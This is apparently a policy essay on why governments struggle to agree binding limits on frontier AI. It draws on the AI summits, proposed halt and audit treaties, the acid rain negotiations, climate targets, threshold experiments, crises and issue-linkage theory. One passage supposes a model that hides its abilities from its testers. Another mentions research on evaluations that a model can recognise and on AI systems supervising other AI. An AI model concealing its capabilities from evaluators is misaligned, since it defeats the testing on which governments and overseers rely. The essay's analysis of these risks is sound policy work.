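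Leicht thinks differences in belief are a large part of the problem. He cites governments' response to an American rule, issued in January 2025, that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He argues that if governments had understood how much AI would matter, India would have tried hard to avoid the second tier and the EU would have vigorously opposed a rule that split its members between tiers. This evidence is suggestive, but two European commissioners did object publicly, and the outgoing Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days. A government that expected Trump to drop it, as he did in May, had a good reason to wait.

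Beliefs can also change during negotiations. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical regulation of a marginal issue. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the early compromises. These leaders had different priorities and little reason to trust those compromises, and the act almost failed. An international treaty would take longer to negotiate and involve more governments, each of which could change its mind at a different time.

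The doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe suggest that taking AI more seriously could make governments either more or less willing to cooperate. A government that expects superintelligence soon may conclude that it must stop the race or that it must win it. Evidence about whether humans can control such systems matters more for a treaty than evidence about how soon they will arrive.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

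Governments have held a series of international summits on AI since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration there recognising that the most advanced models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together and cooperate on policy, but each remained free to decide what to do about any particular model. A smaller group, without China, also supported government testing of frontier models before release.

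The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises, mostly from companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to work on shared risk thresholds. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

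Governments had not agreed on any such thresholds by the Paris summit of February 2025. France and India led the meeting, and about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that gave much less attention to catastrophic risk. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. American vice-president JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". France announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI to coincide with the summit.

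More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It dealt largely with access to AI and its benefits, and its initiatives were voluntary. The American delegation endorsed it while again rejecting global governance of AI.

The number of signatories almost tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. This is weak evidence for a trade-off between depth and participation, because the first declaration also required little. The larger change was in the subject of the meetings. Each host brought its own near-term aims, and many more governments now care about access and investment than about loss of control. Leicht similarly argues that as more countries began to care about AI, they stopped going along with Britain's original focus on safety.

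The summits may still have changed some behaviour. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. After the Seoul summit, more companies published rules for handling dangerous models. But several leading developers had already published such rules, and Britain had planned its institute before the Bletchley summit began, so the summits can account for only part of this change.

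The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more than 40 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It allows exemptions for national security and does not limit how powerful a model may be. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither can bind a government.

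### What a binding limit would require

Two proposed treaties show how far these promises are from a binding limit on frontier AI. The stricter one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods.

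The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some models that already existed in 2025 exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times as much compute. The limit is also a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the governments GCSP describes would start applying extra scrutiny.

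To enforce the limit, governments would have to find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips. Because better algorithms can make a model more capable without extra computing power, the coalition would also restrict some AI research. It could sanction countries that refused to take part and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence.

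Almost every government would have to give up one of its current priorities. The United States would lose its lead, and China would have to accept inspectors. India and African countries could keep using existing AI but would have to place any large group of chips under foreign monitoring. Cheating could also bring a quick advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, so inspectors would need to discover a secret project within months to deter it.

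Governments would accept the drawbacks of a halt only if they agreed that superintelligence is possible and may come fairly soon, that developers are not on course to keep it under control, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is too high. They would also have to doubt that licensing or better safety rules could reduce the danger enough. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments worried about mass unemployment or misuse might also support a halt, but those governments would have less drastic options, such as taxing AI profits or restricting access to dangerous models.

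Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, their security against theft, and the developers' risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

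This treaty requires less agreement about the future. Its members would only have to believe that some future model might be too dangerous to build and that auditors could recognise it in time, not that current methods lead to extinction. But they would have to let an international body stop a national company just when its model was most valuable. A government that thinks AI is almost completely good would expect to lose a great deal from such a pause and to prevent very little harm.

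## Building common priorities

Building common priorities means trying to get reluctant governments to rank a shared danger higher, so that they will accept a stricter treaty. The four main methods are assessing the science jointly, setting a shared numerical target, agreeing on actions without agreeing on the reasons for them, and using the political opening after a crisis.

### Joint scientific assessment

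Governments facing a technical danger may not know what their own interests are. When lakes turn acidic, for example, a government cannot tell whether its country is mainly a source or a victim of the pollution until someone traces where the acid comes from. Haas (1992) argues in *Introduction* that governments then turn to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise on the problem. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

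In Haas's account, officials who face uncertainty first seek advice from experts. The experts interpret the problem, and the officials use that interpretation to work out what their country should want. Some experts then gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, which helps their views last. If the experts' network crosses borders, officials in several countries hear the same explanation and may find that their interests overlap. Persuading officials and ministers therefore matters more than persuading the public.

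*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes how American scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with both American policymakers and Soviet scientists. Their view of nuclear deterrence spread through the US government and helped prepare for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. But missile defences were also expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, so the American and Soviet governments both had near-term reasons to limit them.

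Experts have less influence when their advice threatens what powerful groups want. Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states strongly affects whether governments follow experts. He cites John Ikenberry's study of Anglo-American economic planning after the Second World War, which found that experts could reach agreement only on issues outside the main political fights.

It is also hard to say how often the method works. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. Studying one successful community cannot show how many others agreed among themselves but were ignored.

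### Acid rain in Europe

The best-known case of science leading to a stronger treaty began with Swedish and Norwegian scientists, who by the late 1960s suspected that sulphur from British and continental chimneys was killing fish in their lakes. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms acids in the air and can travel more than a thousand kilometres. The countries blamed for the damage were sceptical. According to Syke, the Finnish Environment Institute, research led to shared monitoring of air quality and ecosystems, and then to the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution.

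Thirty-four governments and the European Economic Community signed the convention in 1979. They promised to limit air pollution and, "as far as possible", gradually reduce it, but set no numerical limits. Some signed for reasons that had little to do with damage to lakes. The Soviet Union, for example, wanted a subject on which East and West could cooperate, and air pollution was less sensitive than arms or human rights.

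In 1985 a smaller group agreed in Helsinki to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. A uniform cut was simple, but it ignored where the pollution landed. A tonne of sulphur may kill fish if it falls on thin soil over granite but do almost nothing if it falls on chalk.

Scientists dealt with this by calculating critical loads. A critical load is the highest yearly amount of pollution that an ecosystem can receive without likely long-term harm, as AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* explains. Researchers mapped these limits across Europe. They also used emissions data, measurements and weather models to estimate how much of each country's pollution fell at home and how much on each of its neighbours.

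The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, combined this information in a computer model called RAINS. The model worked in four steps:

1. It estimated each country's sulphur emissions from its energy use.
2. It calculated where the sulphur would fall.
3. It compared the amount falling on each area with the critical load there.
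4. It searched for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would bring pollution down to a chosen level.

In some places no affordable cut would bring pollution below the critical load. Negotiators therefore aimed to close about 60 per cent of the gap between existing pollution and the critical loads. IIASA's *LRTAP overview* records that they adopted the institute's cost-effectiveness approach as a guiding rationale for the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. The protocol gave each country its own target. Germany had to cut its emissions by 83 per cent between 1980 and 2000, while Greece did not have to cut at all. Britain, which had rejected the 30 per cent cut in 1985, accepted cuts of 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010.

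IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls RAINS the first computer model to be at the centre of negotiations on a major environmental agreement. The model clearly affected how governments divided up the work, but it is less clear whether it made them care more about acid rain or do more than they would have done anyway.

Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, compared the 1994 targets with the cuts they estimated each country would have made in its own interest without a treaty, and with the cuts that would have been best for all the countries together. The protocol was not a major advance by either comparison.

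Several other changes reduced sulphur emissions in the same years. Britain replaced many coal power stations with gas, which was cheaper. Heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989. The European Community directive on large power plants, which Britain had eventually accepted, already required cuts. European emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by at least 80 per cent from their peak, but the protocol can account for only part of that fall.

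The clearest change in a government's priorities came earlier, in West Germany. It resisted international limits on air pollution until 1982, when reports that its own forests were dying alarmed the public. It then became one of the strongest supporters of cuts. Scientific evidence helped cause this change because it showed damage at home rather than in Norway. The widespread forest death that Germans feared did not happen, which suggests that a shared priority based partly on a mistaken forecast can still produce a useful policy.

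Joint science can also reveal that interests differ. The maps showed that wind carried much of Britain's sulphur abroad, which gave Britain a reason to do less. RAINS could help because governments accepted different targets and power stations could remove sulphur at a bearable cost. Its success may not transfer easily even to similar problems. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that many factors affect whether negotiators accept a model, and that attitudes to acid rain models differed between Europe and North America.

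### The 2°C target

A shared numerical target gives governments a common goal and lets everyone see whether they are on course to meet it. Its advocates need to persuade heads of government, who can commit the whole state, and the finance and energy ministers who must carry out that commitment.

European Union ministers endorsed a 2°C limit on warming in 1996. Almost every government accepted it at UN talks in Cancún in 2010, and the Paris Agreement later tightened it. The limit still did not determine how much each country should cut its emissions.

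In 2021 the UN's climate science panel estimated that the world could emit about 1,150 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and keep a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so dividing this budget by population would give it about 46 billion tonnes, or roughly nine years of its present emissions. It produces about 13 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so its share would rise to about 150 billion tonnes, or roughly thirty years, if the budget were divided by current emissions. Other rules take account of past emissions or ability to pay. Each government can therefore sincerely support the 2°C limit while defending the rule that requires the smallest emissions cuts from it.

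Economists can calculate the cheapest way to keep warming below 2°C, much as the RAINS model did for reducing sulphur pollution. But many of the cheapest emissions cuts are in poorer countries, which expect richer ones to pay for them. Under the sulphur protocol, each government mostly paid for its own cuts, which cost far less than replacing fossil fuels would.

The 2°C target did help some people press their own governments. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The case relied partly on scientific estimates of what developed countries had to do to keep warming below 2°C. A target can therefore change policy in a country whose courts will enforce it, even when governments have not agreed how to share the burden.

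### What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

In an experiment published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied why governments might agree on a target and then do too little to meet it. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute any of them. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum.

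In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. An equal share of 15 chips would cost each student €6. If everyone else gave their share, a student who held back one €1 chip would save €1 but lose €15 and the €0.05 payment, so students who expected the others to contribute had no reason to cheat.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, so each additional chip in that range reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A chip cost the student who contributed it €1. The lower risk was worth €0.15 to that student, or €0.20 with the payment, and the total benefit to the group was €2. The ten students would have done best as a group if they had all contributed everything, but each could gain by contributing less.

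The students behaved much as this arithmetic implies. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed ambitious targets, pledged less than those targets required and then gave less than they had pledged. These groups usually contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made disaster certain.

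A second experiment, published in 2014, varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, with a sharp change between the two. With the first experiment's payoffs, that change should come at a width of about 16 chips. When the range is narrower than that, giving a €1 chip reduces the student's own expected loss by more than €1.

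All the students faced the same loss and the same costs, so this failure came from free-riding and not from different priorities. Making people care more about the disaster could still help, but a small rise in concern might change almost nothing. With a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to rise from €15 to €95 before a €1 chip was worth giving. Better evidence about where the danger begins could change behaviour without making anyone care more.

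Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before humans might lose control of it. Governments can measure the computing thresholds in existing and proposed rules, but crossing one slightly is not known to be disastrous. A government that is unsure where the danger lies has a reason to think that one more training run will make little difference. The experiments suggest that research on warning signs may help cooperation more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be.

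However, the comparison with AI is loose. In the experiments, as with climate change, the danger depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. With AI, a single developer might build an uncontrollable system, so restraint by nine countries would not make up for a lack of restraint in the tenth. The students also played for small sums and could not punish one another or sign a binding agreement.

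### Agreeing on actions without agreeing on reasons

Governments may not need the same priorities if they can support the same action. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement and, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people think humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope obscure species will provide medicines. They can all support the same law without settling which reason is right.

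People also often agree on a general principle but disagree about how it applies. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators agree that a regulation should provide "a margin of safety" and leave an agency to decide what that means. Sunstein calls these agreements incompletely theorized too, but they postpone the dispute, while an agreement on a particular action settles what people will do.

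This method does not change how governments rank their priorities. In the model of laboratory safety, the reluctant state would give the risk no more weight than before, so it would still not accept a stricter treaty. The method can help negotiators find measures that every government would already accept but has overlooked because officials were arguing about principles. Negotiators then only have to persuade each government that the measure serves one of its own goals.

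Stix and Maas apply the idea to AI researchers, who often divide into those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more powerful future systems. They suggest that both groups could support limits on military AI, precautions before publishing research that others could misuse, and measures against AI-generated disinformation. Campaigners can support the same rule on disinformation whether they fear that it will distort next year's election or that it will leave society unable to respond to a later catastrophe.

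The proposal concerns scholars and is harder to apply to states. Sunstein's main examples come from courts, which have to decide each case and can bind the losing side. States can walk away, so this kind of agreement works only where each state finds the action worthwhile. Testing AI models before release, which the United States, the EU and China already favour, is a promising candidate because they can support it without agreeing on which danger matters most. They would still have to agree on who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails.

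Stix and Maas identify three weaknesses in such an agreement. It may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out where the shared support ends. Suppose two governments agree to test models, one because it fears hackers and the other because it fears loss of control. If a new model cannot help hackers but hides its abilities from its testers, the first government may want to release it and the second to block it. An early agreement can also end a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy. And negotiators may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible" development, that commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore recommend tying any agreement to specific actions.

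### Expert bodies on AI

The closest equivalent to a joint scientific assessment for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

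These experts largely share standards for judging evidence, but they disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, so they are not yet an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Officials who consult them therefore hear a range of views and can choose the one that suits their existing plans.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus avoids some of this disagreement by addressing only what researchers should study. It came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and several government safety institutes. The contributors agreed on research priorities such as tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Most of this research would not make any country give up its lead,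 so it is a good subject for an incompletely theorized agreement.

The contributors also acknowledged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More agreement among scientists would not create those incentives.

The UN has created two bodies with much wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, and their task is to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue brings together governments and others, and its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military uses of AI.

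When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The American government called the panel an overreach by the UN, although its members included two American scientists. The government objected to the UN's role more than to any scientific finding, so better evidence from the panel may not change its position.

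States also decide what happens to experts' advice. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, studied international work on AI up to mid-2025. Companies, scientists and campaigners took part in many discussions, but states set the agenda, negotiated the texts and chose how to carry them out. Their commitments were not legally binding, and only a few states participated actively and continuously in the most important work.

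It is hard to find a government that has adopted a binding limit on AI because of any of these bodies. The nearest example is in Europe, where Bengio also led one of the groups that drafted the code of practice under the AI Act. Haas's theory predicts this kind of influence, in which experts help write the rules. But the EU had already passed the act that required a code, so the experts affected the code's details more than the decision to regulate.

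The UN panel is also very new. Fifteen years passed between the air pollution convention and the Oslo protocol, and governments may not have that long to act on AI.

### Would a crisis align priorities?

A crisis makes a distant danger immediate, so a government that would not give up growth for a benefit in twenty years may do so to stop banks failing this week. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that an AI crisis could therefore make a binding agreement possible. A crisis can weaken vetoes and concentrate authority in a few officials and experts, but only until public attention moves on. Those officials then have to be persuaded that the event was a shared danger and not one country's mistake or attack.

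They compare three crises:

| Crisis | What helped or hindered cooperation | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Shared economic harm, well-understood causes, existing institutions | The Financial Stability Board and tougher capital standards for banks |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Quick technical response, but no international body in charge | Very little |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Disputed origins, politicised science, competition for vaccines | Weak coordination and an incomplete treaty |

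The 2008 financial crisis supports this argument best. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and had emergency powers. G20 leaders turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against losses. Poorer countries had little say in these rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the result partly to harm that fell equally on all major economies. This overstates how similar those economies' positions were, because no major bank collapsed in China, Canada or Australia. Those countries may have cooperated because they feared the crisis would spread or wanted a place in the institutions that would write the rules. Basel III also relies on each country to put the standards into its own law.

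In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. It disrupted British hospitals and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain then strengthened its national system for handling cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that the attack clarified international norms against attacking hospitals and other critical services, but governments had already drafted those norms at the UN by 2015. They concede that WannaCry produced minimal international governance. The attack is therefore evidence that a crisis can change one country's policy, but not that a crisis can align the policies of several countries.

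COVID-19 is a serious problem for the theory that severe harm is enough to create a common priority. The pandemic killed more than seven million people by official counts, and almost every government suffered politically and economically. Yet governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another, and they still have not agreed on how to exchange virus samples for vaccines.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. These conditions fit the three cases, but Wilkinson and colleagues derived them from those same cases, only one of which led to substantial international rules.

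The harm from the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was very unequal, and Soviet officials at first concealed the accident. Yet within five months governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and the other on helping the countries affected. Equal harm was therefore not essential for agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the talks, and the conventions required little, since neither limited how countries built or ran reactors. A crisis may speed up agreement on modest commitments without making more demanding ones possible.

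An AI crisis could also push governments apart. If a model developed in one country caused a disaster in another, the victim might see it as an attack or as negligence. A government that concluded AI was more powerful than it had thought might decide it had to build the strongest system first. To bring governments together, a crisis involving loss of control would also have to be severe enough to change their minds and small enough for them to recover from.

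Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a disaster by giving AI safety institutes formal roles in a crisis, setting up emergency channels between governments, and drafting treaties. Governments would agree on the main obligations and wording while pressure was low. They could leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until they were ready to bring the treaty into force.

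Drafting in advance would save time, but it would require governments to settle the questions on which their near-term priorities differ most. Governments that postponed these questions would have to settle them during a crisis, when each would also be trying to protect its own companies and citizens.

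## How issue linkage makes agreement possible

Unlike common-priority building, issue linkage leaves a reluctant government's priorities as they are. Governments can exchange concessions across issues, so that each gains overall from a package even if it dislikes part of it. They can also use one agreement to enforce another, by cancelling both if anyone breaks either.

### Exchanging concessions

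Suppose state A wants strict safety rules for virus laboratories, and state B wants to sell its medicines in A's market. A would gain 5 from the rules, and B would lose 2. B would gain 4 from market access, and A would lose 1.

| Measure | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | +5 | −2 |
| Market access | −1 | +4 |
| Both together | +4 | +2 |

Country B would reject the safety rules alone, and Country A would reject market access alone. Both would accept the package, even though neither has come to care more about the other's issue.

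A package works only if each government gains more on the measures it values than it loses on the others. Suppose the second measure is a system for reporting disease outbreaks, which is worth 1 to A and −1 to B. The package now gives A 6 and B −3, so B refuses.

Linkage can also make an agreement deeper. In the earlier depth model, B would accept safety rules only up to a depth of 2, but the joint gain was largest at about 2.67. If A adds market access on the terms in the table, B will accept a depth of up to about 3.24. At 2.67, A then gains 11.44 and B gains 2.22, compared with 10 and zero at a depth of 2 without market access.

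In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) used the economic theory of exchange to explain how linking issues could help governments reach more agreements that benefit them all. They observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of the time seemed instead to be attempts by a country with a strong position on one issue to get its way on others.

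For example, suppose a fishing agreement would give A 5 and B 2. Both would benefit from signing it alone, but A refuses to sign unless B also accepts the reporting system. The package gives A 6 and B 1. B still gains, but A has taken half of what B would have gained from the fishing agreement alone.

If the fishing agreement had been worth only 0.5 to B, adding the reporting system would have left B with a loss, and B would have refused both. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) shows that adding an issue can create room for agreement, give one side more of the gains, or prevent an agreement that was possible before. Removing an issue can have the same effects, so negotiators who are stuck should consider dropping an issue as well as adding one.

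Two governments can oppose each other on every issue and still have something to trade. Suppose governments A and B dispute a fishing ground and a mine. A values the fishing ground at 10 and the mine at 4, and B values them the other way around. If they split both equally, each gets 7. If each takes the one it values more, each gets 10.

McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, argues that the more two sides differ in how they value the linked issues, the more willing they are to reveal what they want and bargain cooperatively. Interviews with national representatives in the European Union supported the argument. But these governments bargain with one another constantly, so they may be more open than rivals would be.

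Exchange fails when both governments care most about the same thing and only one can have it. Suppose A and B each value leading in a technology at 10, and everything else A could offer is worth 6 to B. No package will persuade B to give up the lead. Finding more issues on which they disagree would help only if A could then offer a package that B values more than the lead.

### Using one agreement to enforce another

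Even if both governments gain from a package, one may take the benefits and then break its promises. B might start selling medicines in A's market and later relax its laboratory rules. Linkage can deter this because a government that cheats on one issue would lose cooperation on another.

Suppose a state has made agreements X and Y. The table compares what the state gains immediately by cheating with the discounted value of what it loses later.

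| Agreement | Gain from cheating now | Cost later | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 4 | 3 | Cheats |
| Y alone | 1 | 3 | Complies |
| X and Y linked | 5 | 6 | Complies with both |

When the agreements are linked, a state that cheats on either loses both, so if it cheats at all it may as well cheat on both. It would then gain 5 and lose 6. The threat of losing Y is more than enough to deter cheating on Y, and with linkage the excess helps deter cheating on X.

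But if the state gains 2.5 instead of 1 from cheating on Y, it gains 6.5 from cheating on both and still loses only 6. It then breaks both agreements, although it would have kept Y if the two had not been linked.

In *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo (2001) models two countries that face a repeated prisoner's dilemma on several issues. He uses "slack enforcing power" to mean enforcement power beyond what cooperation on an issue requires. If the countries are alike and no issue affects the value of another, a single agreement covering all the issues is best. Rules that prevent governments from linking issues, such as limits on retaliation across different areas of trade, can only make the countries worse off.

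This result assumes that governments know exactly what each side would gain and lose. With that knowledge, they would leave X out whenever including it would destroy Y. Real governments have to guess, and if they guess wrong, they can lose an agreement that was working.

Linkage also doesn't help if every agreement has the same weakness. With two copies of X, a state would gain 8 from cheating and lose 6, so it would still cheat. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, traces this result to earlier work on companies that collude in several markets. When the countries and the issues are alike and independent, linkage raises the temptation and the punishment by the same proportion.

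A package of linked agreements can be more exposed to a change of government than its strongest part would be alone, because some governments care less about the future than others. Suppose a new government gives every later loss a fifth less weight than its predecessor did. The loss from breaking the linked agreements falls from 6 to 4.8, which is less than the gain of 5, so the new government breaks both. It would have kept Y by itself, because the loss from breaking Y would still have been 2.4 and the gain only 1.

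### When issues affect each other

The discussion so far has assumed that success on one issue does not change the value of success on another. Economists call such issues separable. Linkage has different effects when the issues are substitutes or complements.

Two issues are substitutes if success on one makes success on the other less necessary. Suppose A sells B oil and gas under separate agreements, and B can gain 4 by cheating on either. B loses only 3 if A cuts off one fuel, because it can use the other, but loses 10 if A cuts off both. If A cuts off only the fuel B cheated on, B will cheat on one agreement. If A links the agreements and cuts off both fuels in response to any cheating, B would gain at most 8 and lose 10, so it complies.

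Two issues are complements if each is worth more when combined with the other. Suppose one treaty limits missiles and another limits warheads. A state that secretly builds only missiles or only warheads gains 2 and loses 3. If it builds both, it has a usable weapon, so it gains 7 and loses 6.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, concluded that linking issues that are complements makes cooperation harder. The 2001 version narrows this conclusion. For example, a government that controls two complementary weapons programmes will be tempted to break the treaties on both, whether or not the treaties are linked. Linkage does harm only if it prevents the government from solving this problem by putting the two issues under separate national agencies that cannot coordinate their cheating.

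If one agency controls missiles and another controls warheads, each would gain only 2 and lose 3 by cheating alone, so both comply. If linking the treaties forces the government to take back control of both programmes, it can again gain 7 and lose only 6 by cheating, and both treaties collapse. But if the agencies can stay independent while the treaties are linked, cooperation is stronger than under either arrangement alone, because an agency that cheats still gains only 2 but now loses 6.

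This solution depends on agencies that the government cannot easily overrule. In Spagnolo's model, it is enough for the law to require parliament to debate and approve any change to an agency's mandate. Governments give central banks this kind of independence, but few would give it to the people who run their weapons programmes.

### Promises at home and abroad

Linkage can also connect a foreign agreement to a domestic one. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma to a government that has made promises both to its own citizens and to another state. If the government breaks either promise, the citizens and the other state both stop cooperating with it. A government with strong reasons to keep its word at home can therefore be more credible abroad, and vice versa.

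Suppose a government has promised its coal regions new jobs, and a climate treaty provides foreign money to pay for them. Breaking the treaty would end the payments and turn voters in those regions against the government, so other governments can trust it more to comply. In Lohmann's analysis, states that the cheating has not harmed may also stop cooperating with the government that cheated.

Governments are sometimes better off not linking domestic and foreign promises. If a recession forces this government to cancel the jobs programme, a strict link would end the treaty too. As with agreements X and Y, the stronger promise can support the weaker one only if it has more deterrence than it needs for itself.

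Domestic politics can also determine which issues governments link. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) models a president who needs the approval of both Congress and a foreign government. Suppose two scales from 0 to 1 measure how tightly the president's country restricts imports and how much the foreign government pays towards a military base. Congress wants 1 on both, the foreign government wants 0 on both, and the president wants 0.5 on both. Import restrictions are currently at 0.75 and base payments at 0.25.

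Congress would veto a cut in the import restrictions on its own, and the foreign government would veto higher payments on their own. But the president can propose a package that sets both at 0.5. Musgrave measures how unhappy each side is by the straight-line distance between the outcome and what that side wants. The package reduces this distance from about 0.79 to 0.71 for both, so both accept. The president gets exactly the policy he or she prefers without paying anyone.

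This kind of package leaves nobody worse off in the model, but the person who writes it gets the best result. Musgrave argues that earlier theories focused too much on bargains between equals. A powerful state can often make a weaker ally a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as when President Nixon tied the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports. Musgrave also suggests that a president's power to keep issues apart may matter more than the power to link them.

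### Payments and threats

A could instead pay B to accept the laboratory rules. In the first example, B would need at least 2, and A would pay up to 5. A does better by granting market access, because A loses only 1 and B gains 4. Linkage has an advantage over cash whenever a government can offer something the other side values more than it does.

Money is more flexible than trade concessions because negotiators can set a payment at exactly the amount they need, but they may have no concession of the right size. Conconi points out that countries can affect one another in only a limited number of ways, which restricts what they can exchange. Payments could make up the difference, but governments rarely use them. One likely reason is that voters dislike sending money to a foreign government, especially a rival, and notice a payment more easily than a change in trade rules.

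Money and concessions can both help A enforce an agreement if A can withdraw them. If B breaks the rules, A can stop an annual payment or close its market. But if A gives B the designs for a new vaccine factory, B will keep the knowledge whatever it does later. A permanent gift can persuade B to sign, but it gives B no further reason to comply.

A can also link the two issues with a threat. Suppose B already sells medicines in A's market, which is worth 4 to B, and A threatens to shut it out unless it accepts the laboratory rules. B would lose 4 by refusing and 2 by accepting, so it accepts. This leaves B 2 worse off than before the threat, whereas the original package would have left it 2 better off.

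Unlike a reward, a successful threat doesn't require A to give anything up. But if B refuses, A has to either lose the trade or show that it was bluffing. B also has a reason to find other customers so that A can't threaten it again. A government that joined for a reward has more reason to stay in the agreement, so rewards are probably a better basis for one that has to last for decades.

### When countries would choose to link

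Economists first applied linkage to environmental treaties to deal with countries that wanted different things. They later applied it to free-riding, proposing to tie a global public good, such as a stable climate, to a benefit that members can keep for themselves, such as the results of joint research. A country that refuses to cut its emissions then loses access to the research.

Governments still have to agree to link the two, and Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, analyse when they would. In their model, identical countries first vote on whether to link a climate treaty to a research agreement, and linkage needs unanimous support. Each country then decides what to sign and finally sets its policies.

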